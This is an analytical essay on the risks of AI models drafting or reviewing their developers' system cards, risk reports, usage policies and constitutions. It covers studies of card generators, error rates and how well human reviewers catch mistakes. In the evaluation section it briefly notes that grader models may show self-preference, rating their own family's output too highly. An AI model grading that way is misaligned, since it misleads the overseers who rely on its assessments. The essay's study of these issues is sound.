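# Risks when AI systems draft their own developers' safety and policy documents

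## The documents and the places where AI enters their writing

Companies that build large AI models publish test results, risk assessments, rules for customers and statements about personal data. Outsiders rely on these documents because most of the underlying evidence stays inside the company. These companies now use their own models to help prepare some of this material. People hold roughly three views of the practice. Some regard a model as a drafting tool like any other, some want people to write whatever they will have to answer for, and some object only to a model helping to describe itself. They disagree about whether AI-drafted text (text that a model produced first, whether or not people then edited it) still binds the developer, and about what outsiders can check.

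Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, and OpenAI, which builds the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Six kinds of document matter here, and the developer writes all of them. Research and safety staff usually do the writing, but lawyers and policy staff write the usage policy and the privacy notice.

| Document | Contents | Main readers | What rests on it |
|---|---|---|---|
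| Model card | A model's intended uses, test results and known limits, in brief | People building products with the model | Whether the model suits a task |
| System card | A longer report on a major model: safety tests, safeguards, the release decision | Researchers, journalists, policymakers, business customers | Outside opinion on whether the release was justified |
| Risk report | An argued assessment of how likely the developer's models are to cause severe harm | Outside evaluators, regulators, the developer's own leadership | Whether present safeguards are enough |
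| Safety framework | The developer's rules for testing models, and what it will do at given risk levels | The same, plus staff who apply the rules | Whether and how a model goes out |
| Usage policy | What customers may and may not do with a model | Customers, enforcement staff | Warnings, suspensions, bans |
| Privacy notice | What personal data the company collects, why, and with whom it shares them | Users, business customers, data protection authorities | Whether to hand the data over |

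Researchers proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents to accompany trained models. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, traces the form from there to a 2022 Meta prototype that explained how Instagram ranks its feed. The prototype tried to cover what a card about one model leaves out, such as the other models and the product choices around it. Developers have never used the names consistently, and Google DeepMind often uses "model card" for documents that hold much of what OpenAI and Anthropic put in system cards.

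Risk reports are newer. Anthropic published a pilot in 2025, and explained that it had avoided the term "safety case" because the term might imply a claim to have met a preset level of risk. Anthropic now publishes these reports regularly under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must also publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, includes such a discussion.

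David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson wrote that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. That kind of hurry makes a quick AI first draft attractive and leaves less time to check it.

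The readers vary widely in what they can see. The evaluator METR has unusual access. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerned Anthropic's February risk report, drew on a version containing five passages that the public version omits, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Academic groups work from the public text. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and evaluates the reporting rather than the models. For Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, graders looked for the five largest sources of usage data in Claude's training, found only a general passage in the Claude 4 system card, and gave a zero.

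Few people can read all of this material. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, said that the system card was 319 pages long and that he had skimmed the parts that had not changed much. A later post, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), advises anyone confused by a system card to ask an AI model.

Some decisions rest on documents that the public never sees. When OpenAI launched "dots", a line of always-on agents, it published a summary of an internal Safeguards Report. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the internal version informed the recommendation of the company's Safety Advisory Group and the leadership's finding that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. A drafting error in the public summary misleads outsiders, but the same error in the internal report could change what the company releases.

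Usage policies and privacy notices are shorter, and people act on individual sentences in them. OpenAI warns, suspends or bans users who repeatedly break its usage policies. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says the company regularly revises its usage policy in light of how people use its models, so somebody has to redraft the text repeatedly. Mowshowitz notes that customers must accept 30-day retention of their data to use Claude Fable 5. A hospital or a law firm might decide whether to use the model based on that fact alone.

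### Facts, judgements and promises

A single page of a system card can hold three kinds of sentence, and a drafting error does different damage in each. These examples are invented:

- A report of fact: "The model answered 71% of the chemistry questions correctly."
- A judgement: "We consider the risk that the model helps a novice make a chemical weapon to be low."
- A promise: "We will not release a model that scores above 80% on this test until outside experts have approved its safeguards."

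Anyone with access can check a report of fact against the log or table of results behind it. Evidence can support a judgement such as "low" well or badly, but no record settles it, so somebody has to weigh the evidence and decide. If a model supplies the word and a tired reader lets it stand, the company has published a judgement that nobody made. A promise records a decision about future conduct, so any change to its scope changes what the company has promised.

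Anthropic has had to correct all three. The list of changes since publication in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a trivial correction to a benchmark score, from 70.7% to 70.6%, and a more important one to the wording of a commitment. Anthropic had restated an earlier commitment as covering "all future models" more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, but the original covered "all future frontier models". A small, cheap model released late enough can outperform Opus 4.5 without being near the frontier, so omitting "frontier" would have widened the commitment considerably. The distinction also affects how Anthropic tests its models. On its Transparency Hub, a public site with short summaries of its system cards, Anthropic (2026) explains that it tested the biological abilities of Claude Haiku 5.5 with automated tests only, without human experts or participants, because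 that model is not at the frontier.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models had posed in February from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* connects the change with the February report's omission of the platforms through which contractors give feedback on the models.

None of this is evidence of AI drafting. People make such mistakes unaided, and Anthropic did not say what caused the errors in the Opus 4.6 card. But the corrections do show that an error of only a few words can be consequential.

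Promises are especially sensitive to small changes in wording. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) stated that the company could deploy only models whose risk score was "medium" or below after mitigation. In September 2026, under a revised framework, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and pointed to strengthened protections. Whether the older rule would have allowed that release depends almost entirely on the words "after mitigation", which an editor shortening the sentence might well have cut.

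### Five stages at which a model can take part

**Running the tests.** Developers describe AI involvement most fully at this stage. To test dots, OpenAI had an attacker model write malicious emails. Each of 100 runs delivered 500 simulated messages, including 166 attacks, and OpenAI observed no successful attacks. It also used GPT-6 Astra to edit records of its employees' sessions so that an allowed action became a forbidden one, and measured how often a reviewing model would block it. Anthropic has a Claude model grade other Claude models' answers to 1,350 pairs of political requests. To test honesty, it had an AI model review about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour.

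The obvious danger is that the grader is wrong. In each of two dots evaluations, one sample was flagged for misconduct, and manual review found both flags to be false. Reviewers caught these errors because they had flags to check, but when a grader passes a bad answer, there is no flag to prompt a review. If the grader and the model it grades come from the same family, the grader may also show self-preference, a tendency to rate its own or its family's output too highly. Careful writing also cannot fix mistakes in how a test was set up. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations 19 days after publication because someone had misconfigured the tests, so even a perfectly accurate drafter, human or machine, would have copied the wrong numbers.

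**Summarising transcripts.** The clearest case involves the contractor platforms that Anthropic's February report overlooked. The filters that should block help with biological weapons had not run there for eleven months, and about 50,000 people had generated some 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

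People read 92 transcripts, so the reassurance about all the others depends on how rarely Claude misses something. No plausible staff could have read 133 million exchanges, and screening by a model is clearly better than none. An estimate of the miss rate would make the screening more useful, and people could produce one by reading a random sample of the unflagged exchanges. The Next Web doesn't describe any such sample.

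Condensing a text can also remove its qualifiers. On the Transparency Hub, the summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 limits the user data in its training mix to feedback, bug reports and data that users have explicitly permitted. The summary for Claude Opus 5.5 lists only "user data". A reader of the second summary alone could conclude that Anthropic trains on any user's conversations. Nothing indicates whether a person or a model wrote either version.

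**Drafting prose.** Here a model turns results and notes into paragraphs. It may add a statement that the source material does not support (a failure of faithfulness) or leave out something the document should cover (a failure of completeness). Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has no sentence to question. A third possible error is misattribution. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had credited to Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, several figures at first carried the wrong model's name. The company gave no cause for either error, and both faulty versions would have read smoothly.

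Samadi argues that a good system card lets the reader follow how a test led to a risk classification and then to a release decision. Weaker cards, Samadi says, "make safety language too fluent", so that confidence no longer matches the evidence. This criticism is about company prose in general, but it is also a concern when AI drafts these documents, because language models easily produce fluent prose whether the evidence is strong or thin.

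**Editing** is mostly harmless for reports of fact, but the main risk is that it changes the scope of a claim. A correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, made three days after publication, clarified that attack testing had covered one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. A human or AI copyeditor who shortened "one key component of the monitoring system" to "the monitoring system" would make the sentence read better but overstate the evidence.

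**Reviewing the draft.** A model can compare a draft with far more internal material than a person could read in the time, and Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review part of its August risk report in this way. However, a reviewer from the same model family as the drafter may miss the same problems. Staff may also check less carefully after a clean machine review, an instance of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For comparison, the draft of Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) went to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to METR. Both saw the redacted passages and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate, and Anthropic edited the text in response. Adding a model's review to that process is a gain, but replacing the process with a model's review may not be.

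### What developers have disclosed about the writing

OpenAI made an early disclosure of AI assistance in March 2023, in the acknowledgements of the system card within the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It credited GPT-4 with help with formatting, text summarisation and copyediting. It did not say what GPT-4 had summarised, or whether any of the summaries appeared in the published text.

According to the same card, OpenAI also used GPT-4 to speed up work on its content policies, the detailed definitions that automated filters use to sort text into permitted and forbidden categories. Staff gave the model draft definitions and had it label test examples. When a label was wrong, they looked for the gap in the wording that had caused it. OpenAI said people still oversaw quality and decided edge cases. These definitions are separate from the usage policy that customers read, but they determine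 how the filters behave. This work is an early documented case of a model helping to improve the text of its developer's rules.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest acknowledgement of AI involvement in its writing. It describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority on its vision for the model. The cover lists "several Claude models" among the authors. According to the acknowledgements, these models gave feedback on drafts, and "in many cases they provided first-draft text" for the human authors.

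The constitution's credits vary in detail. Amanda Askell wrote most of the document. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of the sections on honesty, hard constraints and several other named subjects, and Chris Olah drafted much of the material on the model's nature. The constitution also credits Claude, without specifying a section or model version. Readers cannot tell whether a person or a model first wrote any of the constitution's promises, such as the commitment to interview models before their retirement.

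The constitution sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, whereas a system card reports how a model did behave. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic assesses how well the model adheres to the constitution, and so measures a later Claude against text that Claude models helped to draft.

For system cards themselves, disclosure is poor. A handful of targeted searches found no figure from Anthropic or OpenAI for how much of any system card a model wrote. The searches were not an audit of every document and did not cover Google, Meta or xAI.

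Without this figure, readers cannot tell whether models write very little of these documents, or write a great deal and the companies see no reason to mention it. Heavy use of AI in testing does not settle the question, because a company can have a model grade thousands of transcripts and still have a person write up the result. The style of the prose is at most grounds for suspicion. Claims about the effects of AI drafting on system cards must therefore rely on related evidence, such as the constitution or experiments in which researchers know which text a model produced.

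## The case for drafting safety documents with AI

People who favour AI drafting first point to the poor state of human-written documents. Most of their evidence comes from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models for others to download. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) counted 74,970 models there in October 2022, and only 42.8% had a model card. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 cards and found that only 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% had copied their risk text from one of 2,672 earlier cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 cards and found information about usage under 97 different headings. It attributes the gaps partly to cost, and partly to engineers, safety staff and communications teams keeping what they know in separate places.

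Large developers have also published safety documents late. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which people were already using, was "forthcoming". A week later it had not appeared. The card Google eventually published was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after the launch.

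A language model could plausibly help with all of this. It can read the papers, code and test results in minutes, put an answer under every heading, use the same headings for every model and redo the work when the model changes. The company still publishes the text under its own name, and so answers for it as it would for a draft by a junior employee or a consultant. (Whether the law agrees is a separate question.)

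Supporters differ on how much checking the draft needs. Rao and colleagues present their generator as an aid to developers, and most academic researchers hold a similar view. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which offers its own generator, describes the output as "ready for review or publication".

The argument assumes that labour is the bottleneck, which is only partly true, because a drafting tool will not help if a company would rather not disclose something. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, while drafting tools improved a great deal. The researchers changed both the questions and the set of companies between editions, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and Wan and colleagues conclude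 that the scores mostly reflect how much priority a company gives to transparency.

AI also can't write up tests that nobody ran. According to the LessWrong post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (SOTA means "state of the art"), OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without its own system card and, as far as the writers could tell, without any safety tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better example of where AI drafting could help, because Google said it had finished testing before release and only the write-up was missing.

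### How a card generator works

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, built an early generator called CardGen, and later systems follow much the same steps. (A data card does for a dataset what a model card does for a model.)

1. Split the card into questions. CardGen has 31 for a model card, such as "What are the known or foreseeable issues stemming from this model?" A language model then breaks each one into smaller questions.
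2. Find the relevant passages. CardGen works from the research paper that introduced the model and the README, the introductory file in its code repository. The language model looks at the section titles and picks the likely ones. It then makes up an answer from general knowledge, and software searches those sections for real passages that resemble the made-up answer. This sounds odd, but a passage that answers a question usually looks more like another answer than like the question.
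3. Draft an answer from the passages. CardGen assigns the language model a role for each question, such as developer or "practical ethicist", and joins the 31 answers into a card.
4. Check the draft against the source. CardGen had no separate step for this.

*Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes a checking step in an IBM tool that documents benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. A language model splits the draft into statements that can be checked one at a time. Software then retrieves evidence for each statement and scores the statement from 0, if the evidence contradicts it, to 1, if the evidence supports it. A score around 0.5 means the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Low-scoring passages go back to a language model for rewriting or to a person.

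This checks faithfulness and can miss serious omissions. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a benchmark mainly in English and Spanish, with some questions in Portuguese. A card that lists only "Portuguese" would pass, because the source mentions Portuguese. A system card that reported a model's two good test results and omitted the bad one would pass for the same reason.

The check also relies on the source being accurate. Liu and colleagues warn that papers and READMEs may overstate what a model can do, and that a generator will repeat the overstatement in the card.

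CardGen did well for its time. Raters compared human-written cards for 50 models with cards written by seven language models. The scores appear to be average ranks from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), since every row of results adds up to 36. On completeness, Claude 3 Opus's cards scored 7.28 and the human cards 1.92. On accuracy, the human cards came first with 6.66, but Claude 3 Opus was close behind with 6.56. But ranks show only which card was better, so a company cannot use them to estimate how many errors to expect.

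### Accuracy and blank fields

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, come closer to counting errors. They tested two tools on 48 popular Hugging Face models. The simpler one, MCTidy, moves the contents of an existing card into a standard template and is instructed not to add or drop anything. The researchers broke each original card into a checklist of single facts, typically about 69, and checked the new card against it by hand.

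The median reorganised card kept 93.8% of its checklist items, and the worst kept 47.9%. Some of the losses were harmless, such as a line asking readers to cite the model, but others were usage tips that users would want.

The researchers also found that MCTidy had invented or misread content in 147 of 1,440 subsections, or about 10%. These errors were most common under "Ethical Considerations" and "Primary intended users", each of which was affected in 15 of the 48 cards. In ten cards MCTidy pasted in the template's own description of what an ethics section should contain. In the card for a DeepSeek model it added broad claims about safety practices that the original did not make. It made these errors while rearranging existing text, which is about the easiest writing task there is. Toma and colleagues regard most of the additions as vague, low-risk and easy to correct. That is fair for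 a public model card, but in a system card an unsupported claim about safety practices is one of the worst errors a drafter could make.

The other tool, MCGenie, writes a card from scratch using the model's files and its research paper, if there is one. It must cite a source for everything and write "Insufficient information" when the files don't contain an answer. The researchers judged 26 of the 48 cards (54.17%) entirely correct and found one to three faulty subsections in each of the others.

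However, AI models graded the cards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote them, was one of the two main jurors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the other, and GPT-5 settled disagreements. Gemini may have favored its own cards, and the researchers did not check by hand whether the flagged errors were real, so the true share of clean cards could be higher or lower than 54%.

In about 60% of the flagged errors, the card misreported the source it cited, for instance by giving the wrong size for a dataset. Another 23% or so were plausible guesses. A few arose because the sources disagreed. For OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper large-v3, the paper describes an input with 80 frequency channels while the configuration file specifies 128, and MCGenie used the paper's number. Someone who had worked on the model would probably have known which number was current.

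MCGenie left about a third of all subsections empty, roughly the same share as in the human-written cards. It omitted some technical details less often than people did, such as the preparation of the training data, which was missing from 20 of the human cards but only 7 of the generated ones. But it omitted warnings more often, and those gaps matter most in a safety document. The "Caveats" subsection was empty in 3 human cards and 12 generated ones, and "Recommendations" was empty in 3 and 11, respectively.

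In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem on a larger scale. They assembled 2,541 entries, each linking a model or dataset to its paper, code repository and Hugging Face page, and built a reference card for each. One language model found the relevant passages, three smaller ones wrote drafts, and an editor from a different model family merged the drafts and checked them against the sources. They then had ten models write the cards from the paper alone.

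| Model | Faithfulness of its model cards (1 to 5) | Share of reference fields it filled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.50 | 79% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.32 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.08 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.97 | 73% |

GPT-5-Mini was accurate largely because it wrote little, while Gemma filled far more fields with less reliable text. Zhang and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between faithfulness and completeness. That claim is somewhat stronger than their results support, because the most faithful model, Qwen, was also the most complete. Qwen had an advantage, since the same model had selected the passages for the reference cards and a larger Qwen model was one of the three judges. The results do show that a model can score high on faithfulness while omitting a great deal, so a developer that measures only faithfulness will not notice what its drafting model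 leaves out.

To test whether the missing information was absent from the papers, the researchers gave the Qwen model all three sources. The judges' scores barely moved, and the researchers concluded that the model has trouble finding facts scattered through long inputs. They also found that their three drafting models agreed most closely on fields like ethical considerations, mainly because the sources contained little to disagree about. Agreement between several AI drafts is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

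A generator can also fill blanks with text from other models' cards. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that rewords its search for up to ten rounds, then fills any field that is still empty from the cards of similar models. It may borrow intended uses and limitations, but not a developer's name or contact details. Borrowed entries are useful as prompts for a busy developer, but they would be dangerous in a safety document because a reader would mistake a borrowed limitation for one the developer had found by testing this model.

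AdaQE-CG also shows that scores can depend heavily on who does the marking. Two AI judges gave its data cards average scores of 4.47 and 4.48 out of 5, and both gave the human-written cards 4.31. Two groups of master's students, however, ranked the human-written cards first on all five measures, for both data cards and model cards. In one group the gap on data cards was almost a full point. The students may not be ideal judges either, but the disagreement is a reason to be wary of any accuracy figure that comes only from an AI jury, including MCGenie's 54%.

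The tools seem to help readers. Rao and colleagues had 50 developers compare an ordinary model card with a report from their generator, RiskRAG, which draws on existing cards and 649 real-world AI incidents. Of the developers, 74% preferred the generated report for arguing that a company should adopt a hiring model. In a later study, designers and media professionals chose between models more cautiously when they had RiskRAG's reports. A generated draft can prompt people to consider risks that most hand-written cards omit.

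### Dependence on the source records

NVIDIA's generator reads a model's code, configuration files and documentation, and returns a full card in about a minute. Oracle has already built it into its cloud infrastructure. In NVIDIA's tests on public models, the generator filled 91% of the fields, and 76% of the filled fields were correct.

NVIDIA then deleted every PDF and text document from the repositories of five models and ran the generator on what remained. It filled 61% of the fields, and accuracy fell to 28%. The 28% comes from a stricter measure that counts only fields someone can verify, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. NVIDIA adds that the generator marks gaps as "not found" instead of guessing. Even so, these figures suggest that it filled many fields with wrong text.

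The web page that reports these results contains a small error of the kind they describe. The AI-generated summary at the top changes the scope of NVIDIA's accuracy claim, giving the 76% as the accuracy on third-party models (those NVIDIA did not build). The article below it correctly gives 76% for the whole test set and about 80% for third-party models. NVIDIA labels the summary as AI-generated and advises readers to verify it.

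Toma and colleagues found a similar dependence. For the 26 models that had a research paper, they had MCGenie write the card again without the paper. The main results were now missing from 23 of the 26 cards, the recommendations from 20 and the ethical considerations from 18. Removing the configuration files made little difference.

So the generators take most of their content from prose that people have already written. By the time a paper exists, its authors have decided which tests to report, how to interpret the results and which limitations to mention, and the generators repackage those decisions. This is still useful for the many Hugging Face models that have a decent paper and a poor card, but much less useful where nobody has made those decisions yet.

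### From 20 statements to 2,000

Suppose that a card contains 20 statements, and that each has a 97% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are correct is

0.97^20 ≈ 0.54

so about 54% of such cards are free of error and 46% contain at least one. A drafter that is right 97% of the time still spoils nearly half its cards.

The resemblance to MCGenie's 54.17% is no great surprise. Across its 48 cards, MCGenie filled about a thousand subsections, or roughly 21 per card. The jury marked about 31 of them as wrong, which is an error rate of 3%. (A subsection can hold several statements, so the error rate per statement was probably lower.)

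A system card is far longer. If it runs to 300 pages and contains 2,000 statements, which is fewer than seven to a page, then the chance that a 97% accurate drafter gets everything right is

0.97^2000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^-27

or, for practical purposes, zero. The expected number of errors is 3% of 2,000, which is 60. For a 54% chance of a clean document, the drafter could afford only about one error in every 3,300 statements, a hundredfold improvement.

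Real errors aren't independent. A model that misreads one table may get ten related statements wrong. This clustering makes an error-free document more likely than the formula implies, but the expected total is still 60. A review that caught nine errors in ten would leave six, and one of those could be a wrong word in a commitment.

People also make mistakes in long documents, as the corrections to Anthropic's system cards show. AI drafting should be compared with the number of errors that staff would make in the same 300 pages, which none of these studies measures. If careful staff would make 80 errors and the model makes 60, AI drafting is an improvement. But a model that is 97% accurate still makes too many errors in a document of that length to justify publishing its draft unchecked.

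### From public model cards to system cards

The 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is not an outlier. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 has 244 pages, according to *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026). Both differ from the cards in these experiments in length and in other ways.

Some of the differences favour AI drafting. The models in the 2026 studies date from 2025, and developers now have much stronger ones, so today's error rates are probably lower. Developers also have better material than a Hugging Face repository: complete test logs, results in databases, and colleagues who can explain an odd number. Ordinary software can copy each score from the database into the text, so no language model retypes it. This would prevent many of the errors in which MCGenie misreported its source.

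Other differences count against it. The most important is that there is often no earlier research paper about a new frontier model, because the system card is where the developer first explains what its tests found. MCGenie did well when it had a paper. Without one, the drafting model has to work from logs, tables and notes, which are much richer than bare code but contain less finished explanation than a published paper. Its situation is therefore somewhere between NVIDIA's two tests.

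The sample also favored the tools. Toma and colleagues started from 944,178 models, kept the 1,000 most popular, and then selected for long, detailed English cards. They acknowledge that results may vary on models with poorer documentation. A developer's internal records in the week before a launch might be extensive but disorganized, with results for several versions of the model side by side. A generator that can pick the wrong one of two numbers for Whisper can also pick the score of a version that the company never released.

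Most of the fields in these experiments hold facts, such as a licence, a dataset or a test score, but a system card also contains judgements and promises. The standard template has no field for a release decision, and none of the studies tests whether a model can draft a commitment without changing its scope. The closest evidence is discouraging, because MCGenie's text differed most from the human originals in sections that call for interpretation, such as caveats, recommendations and the reasons for choosing a dataset.

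Outsiders could repeat much of the checking in these studies because the papers and repositories are public. They mostly can't do the same for a system card, because the evidence that matters most to a release decision is not public, as Samadi (2026) notes in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*. A developer can run a statement-by-statement check like IBM's on its own draft, but readers have to trust that it ran the check and acted on the low scores.

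The case for AI drafting is therefore strongest for the parts of a system card that report facts, provided that every statement links to a record and the draft is separately checked for omissions. It is weakest for judgements and promises. Someone still has to review even the factual parts, and it is unclear how well people do this. Wan and colleagues worked in roughly this way on their transparency index. They used AI agents to look for information about company practices and then reviewed every item by hand. They found that the agents helped, but the project still took a year.

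## The case for people writing the documents they answer for

Some people think staff should write safety documents themselves because writing a claim is a good way to find out whether it is true. Suppose a researcher is explaining why a new model poses little biological risk and starts to write that it did badly on three tests. While looking up the scores in a results table, the researcher notices that two of them came from an earlier version of the model. Somebody now has to rerun those tests or weaken the claim. If an AI had written the paragraph from the same table, the researcher would have read that three poor scores support a low risk rating, which sounds right, and might never have opened the table.

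On this view, a company that delegates the draft to an AI system gives up a check, and reviewing the draft only partly replaces it. The person who signs the document may also be unable to explain why the risk is "low" and not "very low", even after approving every sentence.

### What engineers learn from writing a safety case

Safety engineers have a similar dispute about assurance cases, which they write in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. One for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents, which makes automating the work appealing.

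In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for evidence that language models can produce or assess such arguments. Of the 14 works they found, only eight included any test of how well the models did. Some tests checked a model's knowledge of the notation engineers use. Others checked whether it could reproduce part of a small published example, which it might have seen in training. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had shown an ability that would extend to a full safety argument in any field.

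That verdict dates from May 2025, and models have improved greatly since. The rest of their argument is about people and holds up better. They say the hard part of an assurance case is the thinking, which a tool that produces the text doesn't remove, and they ask, "How much can you save by automating away some typing?" Such a tool may even make the thinking harder to do well and more tempting to skip. Supervising a draft is also a different task from writing one, and they note that we don't know how well people do it.

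Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, distinguishes people who produce good cases because they struggle, which is how they come to understand the system, from people who produce good cases despite the struggle and would lose nothing if a machine took it over. British nuclear regulators' principles treat the safety case partly as a way for a company to show that it understands its own plant. Bloomfield argues that someone who sees the report as merely a product will automate it very differently from someone who thinks its main purpose is understanding.

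This distinction limits the argument, because people probably learn more from deciding what 300 scores mean than from copying them into tables. People can also write these documents without much thought. Rao and colleagues found that 96% of the model cards that mentioned risks had copied the text from an earlier card, and whoever pasted it in presumably did little to check the claims against the evidence.

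### Authors, signatories and accountability

Medical journals already have a rule on AI and authorship, and people often cite it in support of human writing. It comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four conditions:

1. contribute substantially to the research itself;
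2. draft the work "or" review it critically for important intellectual content;
3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for all of it, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy.

Chatbots fail the last condition, so journals should not list them as authors. The Committee on Publication Ethics agrees, and adds that AI tools are not legal entities and cannot declare a conflict of interest.

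The rule supports this case less than it first appears to, because ICMJE requires people to answer for the text but not to write it. Because of the "or" in the second condition, a researcher who did the experiments, let an AI write them up and then reviewed the text critically can still be an author. ICMJE does ask for disclosure, and a section it added in January, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* (ICMJE, 2026), tells authors to state which tool they used and for what purpose. OpenAI's 2023 acknowledgement of GPT-4's help comes close to meeting that standard.

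Philosophers have also attacked the rule's reasoning. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (Journal of Medical Ethics, 2025) accepts that an AI cannot answer for a paper but denies that an author has to be able to. The objection matters a good deal for academic credit but very little for safety documents. Anthropic, for example, still has to answer for what it promises in Claude's constitution, which lists several Claude models among its authors.

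A more useful requirement from the journal editors (ICMJE) is that each author know which co-author is responsible for which part of the paper. An executive who signs off on a 300-page system card did not write most of it, with or without AI, and nobody expects them to explain every test, but they can ask the researcher who wrote the section. If a model drafted the section and a researcher skimmed it, there may be nobody to ask. The model will produce an explanation on request, but one written afterwards does not record how the company reached its judgement.

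The accountability argument therefore requires that, for each judgement, a person understood the evidence and made the decision. It doesn't strictly require that person to write the text. There is now some evidence on whether people who review a finished draft meet this requirement.

### How many errors reviewers catch

In a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the errors were a misspelled medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

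PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts, four of them faulty, and missed two thirds of the faulty ones on average. For each faulty draft, at least 13 doctors missed the error, and between 35% and 45% sent the reply without changing a word. Only one doctor fixed all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts.

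The doctors were experienced, the task was familiar, and the errors were serious. But every doctor worked from AI drafts, so the study cannot show how many mistakes they would have made writing their own replies. The patients were also invented, and doctors might read faster when they know that no child will fall ill. With 20 participants and four errors, the two-thirds figure is rough.

Other medical evidence is more favorable to human review. *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot. A person who has just heard the patient has a good chance of noticing a wrong word, but a reviewer who was not present for a safety test has no memory of it to compare the text with.

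How often people catch an error depends heavily on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a suggested value "according to the AI", which the researchers had written by hand. Participants corrected 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values that came from the wrong year or category. They corrected 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

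All of this happened with the correct number or rule on the same screen, but a reviewer of a system card usually has to find the log. The errors that matter most in a system card resemble the last group. If the card says "all future models" where the original commitment was "all future frontier models", the sentence looks fine, and a reviewer needs to know what the company meant by "frontier" to catch the error.

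Beck and colleagues told half the participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra work led them to reject fewer suggestions, including fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy barely changed. A cash bonus for the most accurate tenth made no real difference. People who distrusted AI did better than people who liked it, which suggests that a company whose staff are mostly enthusiastic about AI may not be the best place to recruit reviewers.

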